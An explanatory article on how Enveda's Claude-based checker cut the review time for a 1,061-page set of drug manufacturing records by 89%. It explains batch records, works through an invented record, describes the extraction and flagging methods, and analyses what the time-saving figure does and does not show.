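# How Claude cut the review time of pharmaceutical manufacturing records by 89%

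## What was announced, and what manufacturing records are

On 27 October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, and the biotechnology company Enveda reported that a checker built on Claude had cut the time to review a set of drug manufacturing records by 89%. The 1,061-page set came from a Phase 2 campaign, a production run that supplies a mid-stage trial in patients. Health Data Management reported in *Enveda urges drug developers to reuse its AI manufacturing-record checker* (2026) that Enveda's four reviewers took almost 26 hours to review the set, while the checker and human assessment of its output together took just under three.

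The 89% applies only to manufacturing records. TechRadar made it sound broader on 2 November, when it circulated an article by Udinmwen (2026), *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs*, under a second headline, "Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%". Pharmaceutical documents also include trial protocols, safety reports, package leaflets and applications to regulators, none of which were in the timed comparison. Enveda also used Claude to draft regulatory documents, but that was separate from the review work.

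The same update, Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), also described research with five other partners (BigHat Biosciences, Bristol Myers Squibb, Divergence Labs, Generate Biomedicines and The Column Group) and Anthropic's own drug programmes, including some for rare childhood muscular dystrophies.

Most of the press focused more on those other parts. The International Business Times article *Anthropic Announced New Achievements in Drug Research and Lab Work* (2026) led with the partnerships and Anthropic's new biology laboratory. The PYMNTS article *Anthropic Buys One-Person Biotech to Prove Claude Can Make Drugs* (2026) highlighted the purchase of Mithril Medicine, the one-employee company behind the muscular dystrophy work. Health Data Management published its fuller account of the record review on 18 November, the day Dan Wee, Enveda's chief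 execution officer, spoke about the project at the HLTH USA conference in Las Vegas.

### Enveda and its paperwork

Enveda, based in Boulder, Colorado, looks for drugs among the molecules that living things already make. Viswa Colluru, who had worked at the AI drug discovery company Recursion, founded it in 2019. According to Move the Needle's *Enveda's AI search for new medicines hidden in nature* (2026), its method starts with a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into fragments and measures the resulting pattern. An AI model called PRISM predicts the molecule's structure from that pattern. Chemists then confirm the structure in the laboratory, test whether the molecule does anything useful, and modify it until it could serve as a medicine. PRISM is used in this early search and has no reported role in checking manufacturing records, which happens years later.

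Enveda had three drug candidates in human testing, for immune diseases and obesity, when it raised $311 million in September 2026 (Wu, 2026, *Enveda, an AI drugmaker, banks $311M in venture funding*). The most advanced is ENV-294, a once-daily pill for eczema and asthma, which Move the Needle lists as in Phase 2 studies. The 1,061 pages are therefore most likely about ENV-294. They could instead be about ENV-308, which Enveda is preparing for later-stage studies, because companies make trial material before a trial begins.

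Enveda needs its drug candidates made in quantity under pharmaceutical rules. Enveda (2026) calls them small molecules, compounds that chemists can build step by step in a reactor. Many biotechnology companies own no factory for this work and hire a contract manufacturer to make their drugs. The industry calls the hiring company the sponsor. Enveda appears to be a sponsor. Health Data Management wrote that Enveda's team resolved some of the issues in the packet "with the manufacturer", which would be an odd way to describe a company's own production staff.

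It is unclear who that manufacturer is. Enveda has a known partnership with one contract manufacturer, Phlow, of Richmond, Virginia, but their joint work was a separate project and is not evidence that Phlow made the trial batches. *Phlow, Enveda apply AI-driven chemistry to accelerate API development*, in Pharma Manufacturing, reports that the two companies ran nearly 20,000 chemical reactions in three months and trained AI models on the data to predict how a reaction will perform.

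Enveda built the checker because documents took so much staff time. Its manufacturing chemists had been spending up to 75% of their working hours on them, according to *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*, a report by 龙 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Wee made a similar complaint in Las Vegas, saying that manufacturing records and regulatory paperwork can take up time and money long after scientists have found a promising candidate.

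The 75% figure is a ceiling, as "up to" indicates, so the average chemist spent less. It also covers document work in general, of which reviewing manufacturing records is one part. Much of the rest belongs to chemistry, manufacturing and controls (CMC), the part of drug development that covers how a company makes a drug and tests its quality. Enveda calls its checker the CMC Document Processor. Regulators expect a CMC section in a fixed format. *AI CMC Authoring Software Comparison*, published by IntuitionLabs, says writers have traditionally copied values by hand from test certificates and stability tables into Word documents, then reconciled the same values across several sections through repeated rounds of review. The comparison covers software meant to replace this copying, so IntuitionLabs has no reason to understate the tedium. Because chemists have this other paperwork too, saving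 89% of the time spent on record review would save less than 89% of their total paperwork time.

### What a batch record contains

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of legally enforced rules for making medicines. It is based partly on the idea that testing alone cannot prove a batch was made correctly. A laboratory destroys the tablets it tests, so it can test only a sample, which may miss a fault that affects one drum of powder or one hour of production. The manufacturer therefore also has to show that it made the entire batch in the approved way. The main evidence is the batch record, which describes each step in making the batch and includes the quantities, times, instrument readings and signatures.

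Agarwal, Bendre and Rojkova (2026), researchers at the software company MasterControl, say manufacturing records are over 100 pages each and mix tables, calculations, images and handwritten notes. Layouts vary between manufacturers, but the records usually follow the order in which the work was done.

Before production starts, the manufacturer's technical and quality staff, normally with the sponsor, agree on master instructions that specify the ingredients, the equipment, each operation and the limits for each reading. For every batch, the manufacturer issues a copy with its own batch number, and operators fill in the blanks as they work, on paper or on a screen. The completed copy is the batch's manufacturing record. It contains printed text that is the same for every batch and entries that are specific to that batch. A large share of the faults that reviewers find are mismatches between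 the two.

The materials section follows the instructions and the cover page. For each ingredient, it lists the required quantity, the supplier's lot number and the quantity the operator weighed out, often as three figures: the weight of the full container, the weight of the empty container and the difference. The operator notes which balance gave the reading and may attach its printout. The lot number is the only link between the powder in the reactor and the supplier's test certificate at the back of the record.

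The equipment pages list the identification number of every vessel, pump, filter and dryer, the date it was last cleaned, and the date by which its instruments need recalibration. If a thermometer is overdue, every temperature the operators took from it is open to question until someone recalibrates it and finds that it was accurate.

The process steps come next and usually make up most of the document. A typical instruction might be to heat a solution to between 60 and 65 °C and keep it there for at least two hours, with spaces alongside for the temperature, start and end times, and the operator's initials. The steps that matter most for quality also have a space for a second person, who either watched the operation or checked the result. At certain points the operator takes a sample and waits for an in-process result, such as how much starting material is unreacted or how much water remains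 in a powder. The master instructions set the value at which production may continue. Towards the end, a yield calculation compares the amount of product obtained with the maximum the chemistry allows.

The record also covers deviations, which are departures from the approved procedure. Staff must record each deviation and, where needed, investigate it. The resulting report gives the cause and an assessment of whether the deviation harmed the product. Ideally, the page with the failed step includes the deviation report's number, and the report identifies the step. Reviewers look for out-of-range entries with no report and reports with no matching entry, which are equally suspicious.

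The attachments come last: test certificates for the ingredients, laboratory printouts, cleaning logs, and a list that matches each set of initials to a full name. To correct a wrong number, an operator must cross it out with a single line so that it stays legible, write the right one beside it, and add initials and a date. Overwriting a number counts as a finding even if the new number is correct.

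The completed record goes to the quality unit, the staff who review records and approve or reject each batch. They are independent of production, so that the people who decide on a batch don't also have a production schedule to meet. Their decision that a batch may be used or sold is called batch release.

One drug needs many such records. A pill like ENV-294 requires at least two kinds of production, synthesizing the active ingredient and making the tablets or capsules, and the synthesis may have several stages, each with its own record. A campaign can also include several batches. If the record length that Agarwal and colleagues give is typical, 1,061 pages would be about ten records, or fewer if the records were long.

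### Why the sponsor reads it all again

The contract manufacturer's own quality unit has normally reviewed a batch record before the sponsor receives it. The sponsor's review partly duplicates that work, but one reason for it is legal. The sponsor gives the drug to trial participants and remains responsible for their safety even when it contracts out production. It has to be able to explain to an inspector why it accepted the batch.

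The two reviews also look for partly different things. The manufacturer's reviewers mainly check whether the operators followed the instructions, while the sponsor's chemists developed the process and know how it should behave. For example, a reaction that has always finished in about four hours might take nine in one batch. If the instruction was to stir for at least four hours, the manufacturer's reviewer may well pass the entry because it breaks no rule, but a chemist who knows the reaction would want to know why that batch took longer. The sponsor also reuses yields, test results and process conditions from batch records in the CMC part of its applications, where errors are harder to correct.

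The second reading does find problems in practice. Enveda's human reviewers found 11 issues in the packet that needed a correction or an answer, and the checker flagged seven more that the team thought relevant. The manufacturer had presumably already reviewed all of these records.

The sponsor does this work at a disadvantage because it has only copies. It cannot check the balance or ask the operator in person what a scrawl means, and it has no authority to correct the original, so it has to send questions to the manufacturer and wait. *How a Pharma Business Transformed Its Batch Release With AI-Powered Document Mining* describes a client of the consultancy A&M in this position. Six people in the client's quality department were manually reading scanned PDFs, many of them hundreds of pages long and some poorly scanned. A&M was advertising the AI system it later built for this client, but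 nothing in the description is unusual for a company that relies on outside manufacturers.

### Three faults in an invented record

The table below shows five lines from an invented record for one step in the synthesis of a drug. The operators, K.R. and L.M., made a product in a reactor, then filtered, dried and weighed it. The lines contain three common faults, though most of the entries look fine on their own.

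| Page | Printed instruction | Handwritten entry |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Weigh 12.00 kg of starting material (limits 11.95 to 12.05 kg). A second person checks the weight. | 12.02 kg. Weighed by K.R., 3 March, 08:40. Checked by: (blank) |
| 31 | Filter the product. Write down the time at which filtration ends. | 4 March, 16:20. L.M. |
| 34 | Load the damp product into the dryer within 24 hours of the end of filtration. | 5 March, 18:05. L.M. |
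| 47 | Weigh the dried product. | Full container 13.69 kg, empty container 2.45 kg, product 11.24 kg. K.R., checked by L.M. |
| 48 | Calculate the yield as a percentage of the theoretical maximum, which is 1.10 kg of product per kg of starting material. Limits 88 to 100%. | 93.5%. K.R., checked by L.M. |

The missing signature on page 9 is easy to spot, but deciding what it means takes more skill. The reviewer first checks the instruction to confirm that this step needs a second person, which it does. Then the reviewer looks for the check elsewhere. L.M. may have initialled the balance printout in the attachments, or a deviation report may already cover the omission. Health Data Management likewise distinguishes a form with a genuine omission from one whose missing information is recorded elsewhere. If the reviewer finds nothing, they ask the manufacturer. L.M. cannot simply sign now and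 backdate the signature to 3 March. If L.M. did see the weighing, the honest remedy is a late entry with today's date and an explanation. If nobody saw it, the manufacturer has a deviation to deal with.

The yield on page 48 is wrong, though it sits comfortably within its limits and has two sets of initials. To discover this the reviewer has to redo the sum with figures from three pages. Page 9 gives 12.02 kg of starting material, and the instruction on page 48 gives the conversion factor, so the most that the reaction could have produced is

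12.02 kg × 1.10 = 13.22 kg.

The subtraction on page 47 is correct, and 11.24 kg of product is what the operators obtained. The yield is therefore

11.24 kg ÷ 13.22 kg = 85.0%.

K.R. wrote 93.5%, the result of dividing 11.24 by 12.02, the weight of the starting material, without the conversion factor. L.M. presumably repeated the same calculation. The error matters because the correct yield, 85.0%, is below the lower limit of 88%, so the manufacturer should have opened a deviation and looked for the missing product. The product might be stuck in the filter, which is harmless to patients, or it might never have formed, in which case the batch could contain too much unreacted material. A reviewer who only compares the written figure with its limits will miss both the error and the low yield.

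To work out the hold time, the reviewer has to compare the dates and clock times on pages 31 and 34. The damp product waited from 16:20 one day until 18:05 the next, which is 25 hours and 45 minutes, and the limit is 24 hours. A tired reader who misses the change of date may calculate an hour and three quarters. The reviewer then checks the deviation section. If a report there gives a sound explanation, the manufacturer has already dealt with the matter and the reviewer can move on. If there is no such report, somebody has to find out whether the product can stand the extra time, perhaps from earlier experiments in which chemists left damp material for two or three days and then tested it. The calculation shows only that the operators exceeded the limit, and the quality unit must decide whether the batch is still fit for use.

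## How the checker reads a record and raises flags

To catch the wrong yield in that record, a reviewer has to read handwriting on three pages, know which numbers belong in the sum, and calculate it. The checker has to do the same kind of work on copies of the pages. It flags possible problems, and Enveda's staff then adjudicate each flag, meaning they decide whether it is a real problem and what to do about it.

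### Copies go in

The copies are read-only. Health Data Management, drawing on Anthropic's account of the project, reports that Enveda's validated document management system remained the record of authority. If a copy differs from the document in that system, the document in the system counts. Such a system stores a company's controlled documents and logs who changed what. The company validates it by testing it and documenting that it works as intended.

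Read-only access limits the harm a software error can do. If Claude misreads a weight, it raises a false flag or misses a fault, but the batch record still contains what the operator wrote. A checker with permission to edit could fill in a blank or "correct" a yield, and the record would no longer be evidence of what happened that day. But copies go out of date. If the manufacturer sends a corrected page 48 after Enveda has copied the packet, the checker will keep flagging the old page until somebody makes a new copy.

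The checker may have had access to more than the packet. 日本時事新聞's *アンソロピック、Claudeによる創薬研究の途中経過を公表* (2026) reports that Enveda connected all its manufacturing documents to Claude. Wee said in Las Vegas that the work had targeted paperwork and standard operating procedures, which are a company's written instructions for routine tasks, such as how to correct an entry or when a weighing needs a witness. Without these procedures, software can detect a blank space but may not be able to determine whether it breaks a rule. Neither report lists the files that Claude could open during the timed run.

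Enveda has put an example of the checker on the code-sharing site GitHub so that other drug developers can reuse it. The repository is the place to look for technical details, because the press reports in Health Data Management and 日本時事新聞 do not name the Claude model or describe its instructions, the list of checks or the format of the output. The public code is "an example", so it may differ from the version Enveda ran on its own packet.

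Models differ in how well they read poor scans, so a company that reuses the code with a cheaper model may not get Enveda's results.

### Turning a scan into text

Software can copy the text of an electronic record exactly, but a scanned page is a picture that software must first convert into words and numbers. The traditional tool for this is optical character recognition, which matches shapes on the page to letters and digits. It works well on clean print but badly on handwriting, stamps and crossed-out entries.

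A vision-language model, which takes in images and text together, can also use the surrounding words to interpret handwriting. If a scrawl appears beside "°C", under an instruction to heat to between 60 and 65 °C, it is more likely to be 63 than G3. But the same expectation could lead a model to read a badly written 68 as 63, and the checker would then miss the out-of-range temperature.

When a table runs over several pages, the column headings may appear only on the first page, leaving bare numbers on the next. Software that assigns those numbers to the wrong columns may read the weight of an empty container as the weight of the product.

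Claude can process page images directly, so Enveda may not need a separate recognition step, but the press accounts do not describe this stage. *From Paper to Structured JSON* (Agarwal, Bendre and Rojkova, 2026) explains how a different system, MasterControl's software, converts batch records into JSON, a text format in which every value has a label. That software is meant to make old paper records searchable and reusable, not to find manufacturing errors, but any checker that works from scans faces the same obstacles.

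The conversion has several stages:

1. A program called MarkItDown turns the file into plain text with marked headings, lists and tables.
2. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a vision-language model, reads the images and the complicated regions, including stamps, diagrams and handwriting. If it is switched off or fails, an older character recognition program, Tesseract, takes over. The system merges the results into the text from MarkItDown.
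3. The system cuts the merged text into chunks of roughly 3,000 tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. It tries to cut between sentences, but it splits a very large table wherever the limit falls.
4. A language model converts up to eight chunks at a time into JSON. For each chunk, the software keeps track of the part of the record it came from and numbers the steps so that the pieces fit together afterwards.
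5. A validator merges the pieces and checks the result.

The researchers chose this combination after trying several specialised document readers, including IBM's Granite Docling and Microsoft's TrOCR. Character recognition alone did poorly on bad scans and heavily annotated pages.

In the fourth stage, the language model's output must follow a schema, a template that specifies the required fields. The schema copies how manufacturers organise their records. A group such as "Processing" contains phases such as "Blending", and each phase contains steps. An entry on a form has a label, a value, a unit and limits. A calculation has a formula, its variables and a result.

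The template helps find omissions. On page 9 of the invented record, the blank space for the second person's initials would become a "Checked by" field with an explicitly empty value, which a program can search for. If a model wrote a free summary of the page instead, it might not mention that the initials were missing.

The validator first confirms that the output is valid JSON. It then checks that every step belongs to an existing phase, that the steps follow the original order, and that references such as "see Table 3" point to something that exists. Finally, it checks the pharmaceutical content, including whether formulas, units and acceptable ranges are well formed and whether the pass/fail entries look consistent. Sections with low confidence go back for another attempt or to a person.

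### The test on three real records

Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on three records of 15 to 66 pages. The records covered capsule filling, contract packaging and the manufacture of tablets of metformin, a diabetes drug. The table shows the results.

| Measure | Capsule filling | Metformin tablets | Packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step accuracy | 82.72% | 80.25% | 75.09% |
| Crude coverage of words | 71.33% | 67.00% | 54.19% |
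| Context-aware coverage | 94.12% | 93.49% | 96.00% |
| Coverage of references | 80.00% | 95.00% | 100.00% |
| Hierarchy, sequence and cross-references (three separate scores) | 100% each | 100% each | 100% each |
| Calculations, conditional logic and units (three separate scores) | 100% each | 100% each | 100% each |
| Overall confidence score | 89.00% | 88.77% | 82.08% |
| Number of step types found | 3 | 7 | 7 |

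Crude coverage counts words, and it varied with layout and scan quality. Context-aware coverage is less strict because it requires only that the essential meaning of each region appear somewhere in the output.

Step accuracy matters most for a checker. A step counts as accurate only if the system captured every field and note correctly and attached them to the right step. Between 17% and 25% of steps failed this test. The usual causes were handwriting on top of print, abbreviations used at only one site, and tables that ran over several pages and repeated their headings irregularly.

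These failures are more likely to affect a check that compares several pages than a check on a single entry. The yield in the invented record depends on entries on pages 9, 47 and 48. If 80% of steps are fully accurate and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are accurate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The risk to the yield check would be lower than the remaining 49%, because the error in a failed step may be in a marginal note rather than in the weight.

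The 100% result for calculations measures how accurately the system copied them from the page, so copying K.R.'s yield of 93.5% as 93.5% would count as a success. The validator checks that a formula is well formed but doesn't redo the calculation. The test therefore gives no estimate of how many manufacturing errors such a system would find.

Processing each record took from minutes to tens of minutes on a single graphics processor, which the researchers compare with several hours of manual quality review. The two times aren't directly comparable, because a human reviewer looks for faults as well as reading. Layout affected processing time more than page count did, and a short, heavily annotated packaging record could take more time than a longer, cleaner tablet record.

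The test covered only three records, and MasterControl sells software to manufacturers. All three records were shorter than the 100-plus pages that the researchers call typical. The researchers expect trouble with records of more than 150 pages, where the account of a deviation and its correction may be spread over many chunks. Enveda's packet was seven times that length, although it probably consisted of several records that software could process one at a time.

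### What ordinary code can check

Once the entries are in labelled fields, ordinary code can do much of the checking without AI. It can add, subtract dates and compare a number with its limits exactly. The harder part is often deciding which numbers to use. The table below shows how the work of finding the faults in the invented record is divided between code and AI, and adds a check on deviation reports.

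| Check | Reading and judgement | Exact work for code |
|---|---|---|
| Second signature, page 9 | Decide whether the space is really blank and whether the step needs a second person; search the attachments for the missing check | List every required field that has no value |
| Hold time, pages 31 and 34 | Read two handwritten dates and times; work out that they mark the start and end of the same wait | Subtract one from the other and compare the result with 24 hours |
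| Yield, pages 9, 47 and 48 | Find the two weights and the conversion factor; work out from the instruction how to combine them | Calculate 11.24 ÷ (12.02 × 1.10) and compare the result with 88 to 100% |
| Deviation report | Judge whether the explanation fits the failed step | Confirm that the report number on the page exists in the deviation section |

A company could avoid some of the work in the middle column by programming the rules in advance, for example by entering the yield formula once and reusing it for every batch. Electronic batch record systems suit this approach because, as Agarwal and colleagues note, they assume that operators enter data digitally into standard templates. But a small sponsor may receive only a few batches of each product, as scans, in whatever layout the contract manufacturer uses. Writing rules for each layout could take longer than reading the records. A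 language model can instead work out the formula from the printed instruction.

Exact arithmetic doesn't help if the software has misread the numbers. L.M. wrote that filtration ended at 16:20 on 4 March. If the software reads the 6 as an 8, the time becomes 18:20, and the wait until 18:05 the next day comes to 23 hours and 45 minutes. That is within the 24-hour limit, so the software misses the fault and raises no flag.

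Some misreadings can be caught by checking related numbers in the record against each other. Page 47 gives the weights of the full container, the empty container and the product, and the product's weight should equal the difference between the other two. If the software reads the full container's weight as 18.69 kg instead of 13.69 kg, the subtraction no longer gives 11.24 kg. A program can then trigger a second reading of the page before flagging an operator error. This check can't catch a misreading of the filtration time on page 31, which appears only once in the table. An equipment log in the attachments might give the same time, but the software would have to find the log and match it to the step.

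Code and models also need different kinds of testing. A company can test a subtraction against known results because the same numbers always produce the same answer. A language model, however, may give different answers to the same question. In Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* (GxP is the industry's umbrella term for GMP and related rules), the data integrity consultant Ulrich Köllisch says this makes traditional testing against fully predefined results impossible. Köllisch compares the problem to visual inspection, which also has built-in variability and which manufacturers already validate with statistical methods.

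For a checker, this would mean running it many times on records with known faults and measuring how often it finds them. One successful run shows only that the checker can find a fault. Enveda ran its checker on the packet more than once. The press accounts do not say which of its checks, if any, run as ordinary code.

One reason to give code as much of the work as possible is that errors are easier to trace than when the model does everything in one pass. If the model only extracts the two times and code subtracts them, a tester who finds a wrong hold time can check the extracted values to see whether the model misread the page.

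### Why isolated pages produce false flags

In Las Vegas, Wee described the value of giving software the relevant context instead of asking it to judge isolated pages. For example, a checker given only page 9 of the invented record would flag the missing signature, even if the attachments or a deviation report 50 pages later explain it.

The same thing can happen with entries that look wrong only to an outsider. An operator may have written "N/A" in a temperature field because the procedure allows it when a vessel is out of use. Initials may look unfamiliar until the reader finds the list of names at the back. If a deviation report already explains why the dryer was loaded late, flagging the delay as an unexplained breach also wastes the reviewer's time.

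Each false flag takes time because a person has to look into it. If a checker raised one for every ten pages, a 1,061-page packet would have about 106. At five minutes each, they would take almost nine hours to clear, about three times as long as Enveda's whole timed run.

Isolated pages also hide real faults, because nothing on page 34 alone shows that the product waited too long.

The simplest remedy is to give the model the entire record at once, but the record's length makes this difficult. At a rough guess of 500 tokens for a page of forms, 1,061 pages come to about 530,000 tokens. Chunks of 3,000 tokens, like those in MasterControl's system, would hold about six pages each, so pages 9 and 48 would never be in the same chunk. Some versions of Claude have been able to take up to a million tokens at once since 2025, so the text of all 1,061 pages might fit, although page images can use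 more tokens than text. Language models have also tended to overlook details more often as the input grows.

An alternative is retrieval, in which software searches the documents for passages related to the question and gives them to the model along with the page being checked. For the blank on page 9, the software might fetch the balance printout, the deviation reports and the procedure for weighing. For long records, Agarwal and colleagues propose either a light version of retrieval or adding a summary of the whole document to each chunk. A model can also run the search itself if it has tools for opening and searching files. Enveda's connection between Claude and its manufacturing documents would allow either method, but readers cannot tell from the published descriptions which one Enveda uses.

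The search can miss the deviation report if the scan is poor or the report calls the dryer by its equipment number, and the model then judges the page in isolation. Köllisch therefore argues that a company has to control every step the data goes through, from choosing and preparing the documents to the search and the final answer. The search can also return an out-of-date document. If the company shortened the hold time from 36 hours to 24 last year and the search returns the old procedure, the checker may miss a breach. If the company had lengthened the hold time instead, the checker could raise a false flag.

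### From flag to decision

To flag the hold time usefully, the checker might write that the operator loaded the dryer 25 hours and 45 minutes after filtration ended, that the limit is 24 hours, that the entries are on pages 31 and 34, and that it found no matching deviation report. An adjudicator could confirm this in a few minutes. If the checker wrote only "possible hold time problem", the adjudicator would have to search the record for the details.

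Health Data Management says a flag becomes useful when someone can check it against the original document. Its article does not say whether Enveda's flags include page numbers, but a reviewer with more than a thousand pages would need them or something similar. Pharmaceutical Online recommends audit records that link a system's responses to the source material, which would serve the same purpose.

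The adjudicator should open the original in the document management system, since the copy may be out of date. The flag may come from a misreading or from a gap that another page fills. In Enveda's timed run, the checker misread only one handwritten note, which it marked for verification. If the problem is real, Enveda has to take it up with the manufacturer. Enveda's staff also decide whether the record is ready to use.

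Adjudicators can come to trust the checker too much, because people tend to accept the output of generally reliable software with little scrutiny, a habit known as automation bias. To counter it, Agarwal and colleagues set their system's confidence scores low, so that doubtful passages go to a person. A similar setting in a checker would produce more flags to adjudicate, which would use up some of the time the software saves.

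Keeping the checker separate from the authoritative record also makes its influence easier to see. If the company stores each flag with the adjudicator's decision and reason, an auditor can later tell whether a correction began with the software or with a person. Anthropic advises life-science companies to build complete audit trails into regulated software from the start. The trail should include dismissed flags, because if adjudicators keep rejecting the same kind of flag for the same reason, the checker probably lacks a document it needs.

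## How the 89% was measured

When Enveda timed the checker on the 1,061 pages, it included the staff time spent on adjudication. According to Health Data Management, the four internal reviewers and some external consultants reviewed the pages, and a member of Enveda's quality team assessed the findings by asking what an auditor would probably raise. The checker processed the same pages in several runs, but Enveda reported a time for only one. That run took just under three hours, which Enveda compared with the four reviewers' almost 26.

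Press reports give both times only approximately. 日本時事新聞 and 龙 put the human review at more than 25 hours, which agrees with "almost 26" if the true figure was, say, 25 hours and 50 minutes. If "just under three hours" means 2.85 hours (2 hours and 51 minutes), the saving is

(26 − 2.85) ÷ 26 = 0.890, or 89%.

Any review time between about 2 hours 44 minutes and 2 hours 59 minutes would also give a reduction that rounds to 89%, so the exact time hardly matters. What the 26 hours measure matters much more, because the saving another company could expect depends on it.

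### Whose 26 hours?

The 26 hours are probably the four reviewers' combined time. 龙 calls the figure the overall human review time, and Health Data Management gives it for the four reviewers together. But neither says outright that Enveda added up the four people's hours, so the figure could instead be the time each person spent.

It is also unclear whether the reviewers divided the packet, at roughly 265 pages each, or each read all 1,061 pages. Health Data Management wrote that the reviewers and consultants "reviewed the same material", which suggests that everyone read the whole packet. But the phrase would also fit if the four employees split the packet and the consultants reviewed it separately.

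The table below shows what each possibility implies. The last column compares the checker's 2.85 hours with the time for one full reading of the packet.

| Meaning of "26 hours" | How the four worked | Staff time for one full reading | Reading speed | Saving against one full reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for all four | Divided the pages | 26 hours | 41 pages an hour | 89% |
| Total for all four | Each read everything | 6.5 hours | 163 pages an hour | 56% |
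| Time for each person | Divided the pages | 104 hours | 10 pages an hour | 97% |
| Time for each person | Each read everything | 26 hours | 41 pages an hour | 89% |

The 56% follows from dividing 26 hours by four full readings, which gives an average of 6.5 hours per reading. The checker and its adjudicator took 2.85 hours, so they saved 3.65 hours compared with a single reader:

3.65 ÷ 6.5 = 0.56.

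Enveda would still have saved 89% of its own staff time in that case, because it used four readers. But a company that has one person read each record would save only 56%, and one with two readers would save 78%. Enveda may also have arranged four full readings just for the test, to get a thorough list of faults to compare with the checker's. If so, the 89% is a saving over a process that Enveda doesn't normally use.

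The reading speeds make it more likely that the reviewers divided the pages. At 163 pages an hour, a reader has 22 seconds for each page, which is enough to skim a cleaning log but not to redo a yield calculation with figures from three pages. At 41 pages an hour, the reader has 88 seconds. Agarwal and colleagues say that manual quality review of a record takes several hours. Three hours for a 100-page record would be 33 pages an hour, which is much closer to 41 than to 163. If the reviewers did divide the pages, 89% is a fair estimate of the time saved compared with one careful reading. The evidence is thin, though, because an experienced reviewer may glance at most of the attachments and spend the time on the process steps.

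Knowing how many records were in the packet would help a little, but the press accounts don't give a number. There could have been four, for example, or ten. If there were four, they would average about 265 pages, and the obvious way to divide the work would have been to give one to each reviewer.

Health Data Management attributes the 26 hours to Enveda's four reviewers, so the figure probably excludes the consultants' time. Including that time would increase the saving. If the consultants spent ten hours, for example, the human total would be 36 hours and the saving 92%. The consultants may also have found some of the 11 actionable issues, in which case the four reviewers found fewer than 11 in their 26 hours.

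The 89% refers to staff time, which is different from elapsed time. If the four reviewers divided the 26 hours of work evenly and worked simultaneously, they finished in 6.5 hours. With the checker, the review took 2.85 hours if that figure includes the checker's running time and one person did the adjudication. Under these assumptions, Enveda would have had its list of issues 56% sooner.

### What the three hours include

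Health Data Management described the three hours as "including human adjudication", which suggests Enveda timed both the software and the adjudicator. 日本時事新聞 and 龙 described the 89% as a cut in human review time, which suggests Enveda counted only staff hours. Both descriptions could be roughly right if the software ran quickly.

If the software took an hour and that hour was included in the 2.85 hours, people worked for only 1.85 hours and the saving in staff time was 93%. If the hour was extra, the saving in staff time was still 89%, but the packet took 3.85 hours to finish. The claim largely holds in both cases because nobody has to watch the software run.

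Setup time could make a bigger difference. Before the timed run, somebody had to connect the documents to Claude and write and test the instructions, which almost certainly took more than three hours. A company does most of this work only once, so the time is spread over the packets it reviews later. The press accounts don't include Enveda's setup time, so suppose it was 200 staff hours. At about 23 hours saved per packet, the company would make up that time after nine packets. Compared with a single reader who needs 6.5 hours, it would save only 3.65 hours per packet and need 55 packets. A small company with one or two drugs in trials might not receive that many for years. Enveda's public code should reduce the setup for other companies, but they would still have to test it on their own records.

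Both times almost certainly exclude corrections. Settling an issue with the manufacturer can take days, and a review that finds more issues creates more of this work. If each issue took half an hour of staff time, the 11 issues from the human review would add 5.5 hours to the 26, for a total of 31.5. The checker's run produced seven additional issues. If it also found the same 11, the 18 issues would add nine hours to the 2.85, for a total of 11.85. The saving over the whole job would then be 62%. The extra 3.5 hours of corrections would go into problems that the reviewers had missed, so the lower figure doesn't count against the checker.

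The comparison may understate the saving. Someone from the quality team had to assess the human findings too, and Enveda may have left that work out of the 26 hours while counting adjudication in the three.

### Estimating the time for other packets

A company can estimate its own review time with the checker from a simple formula, with every term in hours:

assisted time = running time + (flags × minutes per flag ÷ 60) + (pages read in full ÷ pages read per hour).

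The last term is for a company that still wants a person to read part of the packet. It must have been small or zero in Enveda's timed run, because a person reading 41 pages an hour could read only about 116 pages in 2.85 hours, or 11% of the packet, and would have no time left to adjudicate flags. Most of the saving therefore comes from pages that no person read in full during that run.

The press accounts give neither the total number of flags nor the minutes spent on each, so the inputs here are assumptions. The software runs for half an hour and each flag takes five minutes to adjudicate. A run with few flags has 20, and a run with many has 100. Where a person also reads a 10% sample, that is 106 pages, which take 2.6 hours at 41 pages an hour or about 40 minutes at 163. For 100 flags and a sample read at the slower speed, the formula gives

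0.5 + (100 × 5 ÷ 60) + (106 ÷ 41) = 0.5 + 8.3 + 2.6 = 11.4 hours.

The table shows the results for both reading speeds.

| Run | Time with sample read at 41 pages an hour | Compared with a 26-hour reading | Time with sample read at 163 pages an hour | Compared with a 6.5-hour reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 flags, no sample | 2.2 hours | 92% less | 2.2 hours | 67% less |
| 100 flags, no sample | 8.8 hours | 66% less | 8.8 hours | 36% more |
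| 20 flags and a 10% sample | 4.8 hours | 82% less | 2.8 hours | 57% less |
| 100 flags and a 10% sample | 11.4 hours | 56% less | 9.5 hours | 46% more |

Compared with a 26-hour reading, the checker saves more than half the time in every row. If it raises few flags, a company could have somebody read a tenth of the pages as a safeguard and still save 82% of the time. Under these assumptions, the checker stops saving time at 306 flags compared with the 26-hour reading and at 72 compared with a 6.5-hour one, so a checker that raises 100 flags takes longer than the 6.5-hour reading.

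Cutting false flags can therefore save more time than skipping the 10% sample. At the slower reading speed, checking 31 flags takes as long as reading the sample. The time spent on each flag matters just as much, and it depends partly on whether the flag gives page numbers.

The formula also sets rough limits on the number of flags in Enveda's timed run and the time spent on each. If the checker flagged all 11 of the human reviewers' issues, the seven additional ones and the handwritten note it had misread, there were at least 19 flags, and the 2.85 hours allowed an average of at most nine minutes for each. If the checker ran for half an hour and each flag took five minutes to review, there was time for 28 flags. If there were 100, the adjudicator had less than two minutes for each, which would be quick for any flag that required searching the packet.

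### How much one test can support

The test used only one packet. Health Data Management notes that error rates and review times for other sites, products and document formats are still unknown. Worse scans or a more confusing layout might cause many more false flags, which add up quickly under the formula. Enveda may also have adjusted the checker while trying it on these same pages, in which case it could do worse on a new packet. But the packet was real and long, so the result doesn't depend on a few clean pages.

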